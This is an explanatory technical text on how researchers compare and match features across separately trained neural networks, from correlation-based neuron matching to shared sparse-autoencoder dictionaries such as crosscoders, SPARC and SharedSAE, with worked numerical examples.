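Spaces can also look different when their features are the same. Networks A and C in the colour example each have one direction for hue and one for brightness. Red and blue are 4 units apart in network A and 3 in network C, while light and dark are 3 units apart in A and 4 in C. This difference in scale alone reduces the correlation to 0.5 and gives every colour a different nearest neighbour in each network. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the networks represent different properties.

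Two networks can also score as very similar when one lacks a feature that the other has. Suppose a feature is active on one input in a thousand. Among 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and only 999 of them, or 0.2%, include the input that activates it. If another network lacked the feature but was otherwise identical, the correlation between the two networks' pairwise similarities could still be close to 1. Averages over many inputs hide such differences, so *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) proposes a measure of how much vision models agree on each input. Its scores can be used to select images on which vision and language models agree more or less than usual.

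Similar spaces are also weak evidence that two networks work the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry could explain why findings conflict on how closely neural networks resemble primate visual systems.

Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis has no criterion for what determines a representation's content, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task. Even if two copies of the small invented network that pronounces letters had identical clusters, it would still be unclear whether those clusters represent vowel sounds or vowel letters.

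## How are features of separately trained models matched, and how many match?

Researchers match features individually to find which feature in one model corresponds to which in the other, because a similarity score for two whole spaces does not show this. They can directly compare the directions of features from two dictionaries of the same layer, but not those of features from separately trained models.

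### Why directions need a common reference

Cosine similarity compares two directions coordinate by coordinate, but the coordinates of two separately trained models don't correspond. The models may also have different numbers of dimensions. For example, Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584.

Suppose someone copies the invented layer for "king" and "queen" and moves its last neuron to the front. The copy computes the same thing, but the direction for femaleness changes from (1, −2, 2) to (2, 1, −2). The cosine similarity between the two directions is −0.44.

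Features are easier to match between two layers of one model than between separately trained models. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the axes stay the same and a direction persists unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers can therefore compare directions from different layers without running text through the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched features across layers this way, and by Laptev and colleagues, who used matches between layers to graph how features flow through a model. Some features will have no match, because a later layer may compute a new feature or drop an old one.

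Features of separate models can be matched in two ways. The first is to run both models on the same text and pair features whose activations rise and fall together. This uses the same correlation formula as Laakso and Cottrell, applied to activations instead of distances, and ignores the features' directions. The second is to fit a map from one model's activation vectors to the other's, apply it to each feature direction in the first model, and compare the results with the feature directions in the second. For the copied layer, the map would put the neurons back in order, and the cosine similarity between matching features would be 1.

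### Aligning tokenisers

Both methods need pairs of activations for the same piece of text. If the models share a tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, each token supplies a pair. Otherwise the tokens don't line up. One model might divide "Fog postponed the ferry" into its four words, while another divides it into "F", "og", "post", "poned", "the" and "ferry".

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) aligns the tokens by opening a window on each model's token sequence and repeatedly extending the window that covers the least text. When all windows cover the same text, the method records each model's activation at the last token in its window and starts again. In the example, the first windows contain "Fog" and "F". The second window is then extended to include "og", so both cover the same word. The whole sentence yields four pairs of activations.

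The last token is the sensible choice because a language model processes text from left to right, so only that token's activation can reflect the whole window. But this discards the other activations, so a feature that fired on "post" and not on "poned" would appear inactive.

### A worked example

Suppose one model has a latent for events that happen later than planned (A1) and one for sport (A2). Another model has a latent for the word "delayed" (B1) and one for rain (B2). The table shows each latent's strongest activation on each of six snippets.

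| Snippet | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow delayed the 8:15 train | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A strike delayed our flight | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The judge postponed the verdict | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain held up the start of the match | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| The band cancelled the concert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add two eggs and stir | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A1 averages 4 and B1 averages 2. The deviations from these averages are 4, 4, 1, −1, −4, −4 for A1 and 4, 4, −2, −2, −2, −2 for B1. The products of the paired deviations add up to 48, and the squares add up to 66 for A1 and 48 for B1, so the correlation is 48 / √(66 × 48), or 0.85. The other three correlations are calculated the same way.

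| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| A2 | −0.32 | 1.00 |

Any matching rule would pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and neither pair represents the same property.

The sport latent (A2) and the rain latent (B2) match perfectly because both are rare and happen to fire on the same snippet. Adding more text corrects this. If A2 also fires on "The striker scored twice" and B2 on "Rain flooded the cellar", each as strongly as before, the correlation drops to 0.33.

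A1 and B1 match because they share a trigger word, and more text of the same kind may not reveal this. If nine out of ten delays in a corpus involve the word "delayed", the correlation between an on-off latent for delays and one for the word would be about 0.95, however large the corpus. Telling the two latents apart requires text chosen for that purpose, such as descriptions of postponements that don't use the word "delayed".

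### Matching neurons

Researchers first tried correlation matching on the neurons of image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with the same architecture on the same images from different random starts, and the networks reached almost equal accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they looked for a correlated neuron in the same layer of another. They found a match with a correlation above 0.5 for 83% of neurons in the first layer, 63% in the second, 37% in the third, 8% in the fourth and 25% in the fifth.

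Li and colleagues suspected that some unmatched units belonged to a shared subspace. For example, one network might use six units to represent faces and another five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. To test this, they predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second were enough for fairly good predictions. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not know why. The low match rates in those layers could therefore mean that the networks had learned different features, or that a weighted sum was too simple to relate them.

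*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models that differed in architecture and task, including some that generate images. The method kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including faces, outlines and shading. The generative models could also produce images that activate the matched units, which helped check what a match meant. For one match, the examples that activated the units fit either "hat" or "red", and the generated images pointed to "red".

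For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. They correlated every neuron in one version with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. With 98,304 candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random direction

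A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation minus the baseline, averaged over the four other versions, was above 0.5. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.35 would fail, because the difference is 0.45. About 1.3% of neurons (1,253) passed. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some fired on a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical texts. Gurnee and colleagues conceded that no principle determines where to set the threshold for calling a neuron universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 and then 0.6 cut the share of universal neurons from 11.3% to 5.7% and then 2.4%, measured in GPT-2 Small three quarters of the way through training.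 More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained universal at the next.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters. They set no minimum correlation and instead counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest. The number of matches grew with the number of neurons *x* as

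matches = *c* · *x*^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. If α is 0.6, this 50-fold increase brings about ten times as many matches, while the share of neurons that match falls by almost 80%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the growth is not simply a result of having more candidates.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition for neurons. In their account, the most important features each get a neuron almost to themselves in every model, while less important ones share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, as this account predicts. Models could therefore share many features even if only a small share of their neurons match, as long as most of those features have no neuron of their own.

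### Matching latents by correlation

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for shared features that are hard to see in individual neurons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia 160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size that has the same tokeniser and training data. Mamba models carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention to access earlier tokens. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent.

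They also made two comparisons with fewer differences. One was between Pythia models trained from different seeds, and the other was between sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same model.

| Compared with Pythia 160M | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The dictionaries | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia | The dictionaries and the model's training run | 0.76 |
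| Mamba | The dictionaries, the training run and the architecture | 0.74 |

The first two rows show that little of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score comes from the change of architecture. Of that 0.26, 0.19 is present when only the dictionaries differ, and changing the architecture adds just 0.02. The Mamba figure may be slightly too high, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many latents to match. When the researchers matched the two models' neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

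More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a match scoring above 0.95. When Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs, they found mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs for more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples. Most latents in pairs scoring below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. A high threshold therefore favours single-token latents, which Heap and colleagues also found in networks with random weights. The share of latents above 0.95 is weak evidence about whether models share abstract features.

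Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

### The geometry of matched groups

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features are also arranged alike. They worked in four steps:

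1. Pair each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in the other.
2. Discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have no word in common.
3. Discard pairs in which several latents share a partner.
4. Compare the arrangement of the remaining directions in the two models.

Between 10% and 30% of pairs usually remained after filtering. This is not the share of features that the models have in common, because the filters remove correct matches for commas along with bad pairs, and the first step pairs every latent with another, even when the match is poor.

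For the last step, the researchers used two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between features in each model and correlates the rankings, much like Laakso and Cottrell's later method. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the combinations of axes in the two spaces along which the paired features correlate most strongly. SVCCA can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so two spaces can score high even if the distances between their features differ.

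Matched features from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. Their RSA score was only 0.195, compared with nearly zero for random pairings. The features have similar arrangements in the two models after a linear transformation, but the distances between features in one model agree only weakly with those in the other.

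Some groups of related features scored higher. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. For 21 country features in two Gemma models, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens to pair the Gemma latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in that sample, so rare latents could easily have been given false matches like the one between sport and rain. Requiring a shared word removes some of these errors but favours latents that fire on the same word.

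The results also depended heavily on how well the sparse autoencoders were trained. Lan and colleagues kept 20% to 30% of pairs when they used published Pythia dictionaries, trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2% to 4% when they used dictionaries they had trained themselves on 100 million tokens. With so little training data, even two layers of the same model could look unrelated.

### Matching through a fitted map

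Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Each map has the form

*h* → *hP* + *b*

where *h* is an activation vector in one model, and the matrix *P* and the vector *b* turn it into a prediction of the other model's vector for the same token. The researchers trained one map in each direction, with a penalty if a vector did not survive the trip to the other model and back.

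To test the maps, they ran the first part of one model, used a map to convert its activation vectors, and finished the prediction with the second part of the other model. The table shows the prediction error (cross-entropy).

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
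| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When GPT-2 Small came first, the combination did as well as GPT-2 Small alone. Every other combination did worse than either of its models. Chen and colleagues describe the performance as close to that of the original models, which is accurate for GPT-2 but overstates the results for Pythia.

A direction *d* in one model becomes *dP* in the other. A whole sparse autoencoder can be transferred in the same way. To use the smaller model's autoencoder on the larger model, one maps the larger model's vector down, runs the autoencoder, and maps the reconstruction back up. The transferred autoencoders reconstructed the larger model's vectors worse than autoencoders trained on that model, partly because their reconstructions can't span all of its dimensions (at most 512 of 768 when transferring from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M). Starting training from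 the transferred autoencoders reduced the compute needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30% to 50%.

This experiment transfers features to the second model but doesn't test whether that model's own dictionary contains them. Matching features would also require comparing each *dP* with directions from a dictionary trained separately on the second model.

Chen and colleagues measured which features kept their role after the move. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" becomes "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it did not. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers found a similar split when they took directions that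 make the first Gemma model answer in a particular language and moved them to the second. Some worked almost as well as the second model's own direction, and others hardly worked.

### Why a match fails

A feature may have no counterpart in another model because the models differ, or because of the dictionaries or the measure used to match features.

Many features are lost when a sparse autoencoder is retrained on the same model with a different seed, so a cross-model match rate is hard to interpret without the rate for two autoencoders trained on one model with different seeds. Both comparisons must use the same matching rule, the same dictionary size and, as the results of Ghosh and colleagues show, the same amount of training data. In Lan and colleagues' comparisons, autoencoders trained with two seeds on the same layer of Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, while two seeds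 for a tiny model trained on children's stories reached 0.94. The score of 0.70 for two Gemma models falls between these baselines, so interpreting it requires a seed comparison on Gemma itself.

About half of the feature pairs matched between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version survived the filters. We shouldn't expect a larger share to survive for two unrelated models, since they usually differ far more than a model and its fine-tuned version.

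Seed stability is even more informative for a single feature. Many latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues returned in 94 of 95 retrainings. If such a latent has no counterpart in another model, its absence is unlikely to be due to chance in training the first dictionary. If a latent returned in only 30 of 95, we would expect it to be missing about two times in three even if the models were identical.

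Feature splitting can hide a match from a measure that compares latents one to one. Suppose a latent in one model fires on 100 tokens in a large corpus, and four latents in the other model each fire on a different 25 of them. The best correlation is only about 0.5, although the four together cover exactly the same tokens. The two dictionaries may also use different directions within the same plane, as in the example of the circle. In both cases, a prediction from several latents, like the one Li and colleagues used, can find matches that a one-to-one comparison misses.

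Differences in timing could also cause matching to fail. Wang and colleagues studied how the two architectures continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after A when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Both use much the same algorithm, but Mamba stores the information about B one token later. If features showed a similar delay, a correlation computed on the same token would miss the match.

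Showing that the second model lacks a feature requires ruling out other explanations for the missing match. One can test this directly by training a probe on the second model's activation vectors to predict when the first model's latent fires. If the probe succeeds, the second model carries the information, but its dictionary has failed to isolate it. If probes fail at every layer, a real difference between the models is much more likely, although the second model could still represent the property in a form that the probes cannot read.

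Matched features can fire on the same text but affect their models differently. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for matches between seeds that tests whether removing either feature has the same effect and whether one can replace the other. Chen and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that switches off an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. When they moved the feature to GPT-2 Medium, it still switched off a head, but it also switched another one on.

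## Can several models share one set of features?

When researchers train a separate dictionary for each of two models, randomness in training can make either dictionary miss a feature that both models have. Training one dictionary for several models avoids this. Latent 500 in one model then corresponds to latent 500 in every other, so researchers don't have to match latents afterwards, and a single label could serve all the models.

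Each latent still needs its own direction in each model, because the models' activation spaces have different axes. The models share the list of latents and, in some designs, the choice of which latents are active on a given piece of text.

### The first shared dictionaries

A crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes that choice once for all the models. Its encoder reads every model's activation vector and computes a single activation *f*ᵢ for each latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the reconstructions for two models, here called A and B, as

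*x̂*ᴬ = *b*ᴬ + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴬ

*x̂*ᴮ = *b*ᴮ + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ

The activations are the same in both lines, while the directions and constants differ. The encoder takes vectors from every model, so anyone who uses a crosscoder has to run all the models. This is a small burden in model diffing, the usual use of crosscoders, where researchers compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own encoder. At each training step, they picked one model at random and used its encoder to select the active latents. They then trained every model's decoder to reconstruct that model's vector from those latents' activations. The finished dictionary can describe one model without running the others.

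Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared set of 6,144 latents on three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three, though not always on the same parts of the same images. On average, only 27% to 34% of a model's firings coincided with firings of the same latent in both other models. Latents that often fired in all three models at once also contributed more to the reconstruction. This suggests that the most important concepts are the most universal, but part of the correlation is automatic, because a latent that fires often has more chances to coincide and also has a higher average activation, which the measure of importance depends on.

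Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) objected in *SPARC* that nothing in this training forces the models to activate the same latents. SPARC adds up each latent's scores across all the models and activates the same *k* latents, those with the highest totals, in every model, although each model keeps its own activation strengths. It also uses a cross-reconstruction loss, which penalises errors when one model's activations pass through another model's decoder.

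SPARC was trained on DINO, an image model, and on the image and text encoders of CLIP. Each latent's score measures how far the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each model overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical labels. The average score was 0.80. It fell to 0.73 without the cross-reconstruction loss and to 0.26 when latents were selected separately for each model. A universal sparse autoencoder scored 0.22 on the same test.

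### Agreement by construction

Joint selection can produce agreement between models that would have selected different latents on their own. Suppose two models process "Rain delayed the train" and only one latent can be active. Model A scores the delay latent 4, the train latent 3 and the rain latent 0. Model B scores the delay latent 0, the train latent 3 and the rain latent 4. Alone, A would activate the delay latent and B the rain latent. Joint selection adds the scores, and the train latent has the highest total, 6 against 4 for each of the others, so it is activated in both models. Comparing the models afterwards would show perfect agreement on a latent that neither would have selected alone.

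Joint selection also inflates correlations. If it activates a latent on a share *p* of tokens, and the latent's strengths in the two models are unrelated but have the same average μ and standard deviation σ, the correlation over all tokens is

(1 − *p*)μ² / ((1 − *p*)μ² + σ²)

With *p* = 1%, μ = 4 and σ = 1, this is 0.94. It is so high because the latent is zero in both models on the other 99% of tokens.

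A fairer test is to have each model select its latents alone, which is also how people would use the dictionary to study a single model. Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on four language models and tried both joint and separate selection. The median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was 0.94 with joint selection and zero with separate selection.

The median correlation of zero overstates how much the models disagree. Each of the four models separately selected 128 latents per token, and on average the four selections had 49 in common. Gemma used only about 7,700 latents in total, while OLMo used about 31,000. Pairs that included Gemma could therefore be compared only on heavily used latents, and their median correlations were 0.74 to 0.77. In the other pairs, rarely used latents outnumbered heavily used ones and brought the median to zero.

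### SharedSAE

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, trains models to select latents both jointly and alone. They used four base models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Each training step starts with the four models' activation vectors for the same piece of text:

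1. Each model *m* has an encoder that gives every latent a score and sets negative scores to zero. The result is a list *a*ₘ.
2. In half of the cases, the method divides each list by its length as a vector, adds up the four lists and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals. In the other half, it picks one model at random and selects the 128 highest scores in that model's list.
3. Every model uses the selected latents, with its own activation strengths.
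4. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's vector, first from that model's activations and then from each other model's, after rescaling them to the right overall size.

For an original vector *x*ₙ and its reconstruction from model *m*'s activations, the error is

error(*m* → *n*) = |*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₘ→ₙ|² / |*x*ₙ|²

The loss is the sum of the average error of the four self-reconstructions, the average error of the twelve cross-reconstructions, and a small term that revives dead latents.

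The division in step 2 keeps one model from dominating the selection. If model B's scores in the example were ten times as large, the totals would be 4, 33 and 40, and the latent with B's highest score would be selected. Dividing by the lengths, 5 and 50, gives totals of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the train latent is selected again. In an early version without the division, Gemma's scores made up 93% of the total. Selecting from one random model's scores during training also matters. When only Gemma's scores were used to select latents, the early version explained 16% of the variance in Gemma's vectors if trained without this step, compared with 73% when training included it.

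Ognev and colleagues also trained the earlier designs on the same four models.

| Dictionary | What selects the active latents in training | Models needed at use | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | One encoder that reads all the models | All | 57.4% |
| Universal SAE | One random model's encoder | One | 76.0% |
| SPARC | Summed scores of all the models | All | 73.2% (61.3% with one) |
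| SharedSAE | Summed scores or one random model's scores | One | 80.3% |
| Four separate dictionaries | Each model's own encoder | One | 83.1% |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The crosscoder explained 68% to 69% of the variance for three of the models but only 23% for Gemma, whose activation vectors are on a very different scale. The crosscoder's low average may therefore reflect a problem with scale more than a problem with sharing features.

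When each model selected its 128 latents independently, all four had an average of 59 in common per token, compared with about 3 by chance. Using only these shared latents, the dictionary explained 72.5% of the variance, close to the 74.6% it explained with the same number of each model's strongest latents.

With SharedSAE's shared dictionary, the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was 0.785. For separately trained dictionaries it was 0.43, even though the researchers paired every latent with its best match after training. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds reached only 0.77, so separate training clearly makes models look less alike than they are. But the comparison favours SharedSAE, because only its loss rewards agreement. That agreement extends beyond the training text, since SharedSAE's correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia.

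### One label for four models

The loss does not use labels, so whether labels transfer across models is a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, ranging from rare to common, and scored their labels on the four FADE measures. They focused on labels with a clarity of at least 0.9, meaning that text written to fit the label reliably activates the latent.

Few labels were that clear. When each latent had one label for all the models, 10.6% of the label-model pairs passed, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for separate dictionaries. To test whether labels transfer between models, the researchers wrote a label for each latent in each model, chose the clearest of the four and kept it if it passed in its own model. This left 30% of the latents. Across the four models, the remaining labels had an average clarity of 0.89, a responsiveness of 0.60 and a purity of 0.42. Labels tested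 only on models in which they had passed did slightly better, at 0.98, 0.63 and 0.44.

Labels that work in one model therefore mostly work in the others, although the averages appear to include the model that supplied the label. The other 70% of latents had no clear label to transfer. Some latents received different labels in different models. One was labeled "marijuana or drug" in two models and "food or drug-related terms" in OLMo. Another was labeled "word-initial uppercase fragment" in three models but "class or gourmet" in Llama.

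In a separate test on 90 latents, the researchers labeled each latent independently for each of the four models, then compared the labels. For 88 latents, all four labels named the same concept. Most of the candidates had been chosen partly for their high correlations between models, so this result is closer to a best case than an average one.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

A shared dictionary would save much more work if new models could be added without changing its latents. Ognev and colleagues froze the encoders and decoders of the original models and trained only an encoder, a decoder and constants for the new one. The original models jointly selected the active latents in half of the cases, and the new model selected them alone in the other half.

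They first left out each of the four models in turn and added it later. On average, the added model's reconstruction explained 98% as much variance as its own separate dictionary did. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its blocks. Its reconstruction explained 78% of the variance, but only 35% if training never let the new model select features alone. An instruction-tuned Llama and Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, did about as well with the shared features as with their own dictionaries.

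*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, August 2026) describes a method that gives models a shared activation space first and then a shared dictionary. Each model has an encoder adapter, which converts its activation vectors into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and a decoder adapter, which converts them back. The adapters are linear, but small nonlinear networks, shared by all the models, sit between the adapters and the common space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and across models and brings vectors for the same text close together.

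Kim and colleagues trained the common space on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then trained one TopK sparse autoencoder on vectors in that space, without labels for which model each vector came from. Its encoder takes a single model's converted vector and selects 32 of 32,768 latents, so a user needs only that model, its adapters and the autoencoder.

The researchers measured the overlap between two models on the same text by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means that the two models share 24 of the 32 latents active in each. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo-2-7B, which was added to the common space later and supplied no data to the autoencoder. In both the original models and OLMo,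 one latent responded to numbers such as "two" and "three", and another to nationalities.

The autoencoder selects latents for each model separately here, so joint selection cannot explain the overlap. But the adapters make the models' vectors more similar before the autoencoder encodes them, and the autoencoder must select the same latents for identical vectors. The overlap therefore depends on how well the adapters align the models, and it is weak evidence that their original activation spaces contain the same directions.

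Kim and colleagues also preselected the models by checking whether a simple linear map could match each candidate's vectors to Llama's. Four of the nine candidates passed, with the right match in about 99% of cases. The other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, scored below 5%. The results therefore apply to models that were already easy to align.

The shared autoencoder is also less accurate than separate ones. Replacing activation vectors with its reconstructions raised the prediction error (cross-entropy) by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times as much as a separate autoencoder did. Kim and colleagues report that the shared version retains 94% to 99% of the separate version's usefulness. On that scale, 0% means replacing the vectors with zeros, which raises the error by 4.5 to 8.7, so even a substantial loss looks small.

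### Features that only look exclusive

Crosscoders can make the opposite mistake, in which a shared feature looks exclusive to one model. Researchers judge exclusivity by the lengths of a latent's two directions. If one length is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction, and they count it as exclusive to the other model. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and found two ways in which the usual L1 penalty distorts these lengths. For each latent, the penalty is

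λ *f*ᵢ (|*d*ᵢᴬ| + |*d*ᵢᴮ|)

**Shrinkage**, which makes an ordinary sparse autoencoder's activations too small, can remove a weak direction altogether in a crosscoder. Suppose the penalty weight λ and the latent's activation are both 1, and a feature contributes 3 to the chat model's vector and 0.4 to the base model's. The penalty shortens the chat model's direction from 3 to 2.5. The base model's part of the loss is (0.4 − *s*)² + *s*, where *s* is the length of its direction. This is lowest at *s* = 0, so the base model's direction disappears. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has the feature.

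**Decoupling** splits a shared feature into two that each appear exclusive to one model. Training can do this because the split doesn't change the total penalty. If the feature has a length of 2 in each model, one shared latent has a penalty of 2 + 2. Two latents that fire on the same tokens, one exclusive to each model, have the same total penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents like this with identical directions.

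To detect both errors, they took each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model, multiplied its direction by its activation, and found the scaling factor that made the result best fit the base model's vectors. They then divided this factor by the one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. By this test, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not.

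The remedy was to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which does not directly penalise the lengths. BatchTopK also makes splitting a feature wasteful, because two latents take up two places among the active ones. Most of the latents that looked exclusive under BatchTopK passed the test, including latents for harmful requests, false claims by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

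Minder and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They added latents' contributions to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions near the start of its answers. The half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, direction length did not identify which latents closed more of the gap.

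Even a corrected crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created a feature or made an existing direction fire on different inputs, because it computes only one activation per feature for both models.

A small sample of text can also make latents look exclusive to one model when they aren't. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE latents seemed exclusive to one model, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens. After further checks without TopK selection, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents that responded in a single model. The four models may have more features of their own than this count suggests, because the cross-reconstruction loss discourages exclusive latents and may leave such features in the reconstruction error.

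### Searching for differences between model families

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. A new model often has no earlier version to compare it with, so a method limited to fine-tuned pairs would miss many releases. The paper also introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a variant designed to isolate features unique to one model.

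Without specifying in advance what to look for, researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a mechanism for refusing requests on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B. The Qwen and DeepSeek models are not independent examples, because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B.

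Differences like these are useful leads when examining a new model. Establishing that a feature is exclusive to one model takes the same care as in a fine-tuned pair, and preferably a probe on the other model. Among Thasarathan and colleagues' image models, some latents fired only in DinoV2, for example on lines that converge in the distance. SigLIP and ViT may lack this feature, or they may represent perspective in a form that their encoders in the shared dictionary did not pick up.

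### Does each model use the shared features?

A successful shared dictionary shows that one list of latents, with suitable directions for each model, can reconstruct every model's activations well, though other descriptions may work equally well. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the directions in their shared dictionary with those in a separate dictionary for each model. Only 23% to 38% had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But they used random directions as their baseline, so some of the mismatch could be the usual difference between two training runs.

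A common description also does not show that the models compute in the same way. Suppose two models both contain the invented layer for "king", "woman" and "queen", but the next layer uses royalty and femaleness separately in the first model and has one response per word in the second. A shared dictionary with latents for royalty and femaleness reconstructs both models perfectly, and encoding either model alone selects the same latents. Every measure of sharing would be perfect, but only the first model uses those two features.

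An encoder in a shared dictionary is like a set of probes trained to read the same properties from each model's vectors. Its success is evidence that the vectors meet Harding's criterion of information, but not that they meet the criterion of use. This is especially true for a model added later, because its encoder is trained to reproduce features that were already selected using other models.

Kim and colleagues tested whether one model can use a vector translated from another. They translated the first model's vector for the last token of a text, inserted it halfway through the second model and let that model's upper layers finish the prediction. The result agreed with the second model's normal prediction in 72% to 88% of cases, whereas the two models' normal predictions agreed with each other in only 59% to 67%. When the text called for the name of an AI model, a combination of Llama's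 lower layers and Qwen's upper layers wrote "I am Qwen". The upper layers can therefore use the translated vector, but they could also use the second model's own vectors for all the earlier tokens. Because the test transferred whole vectors, it does not show which features the upper layers used.

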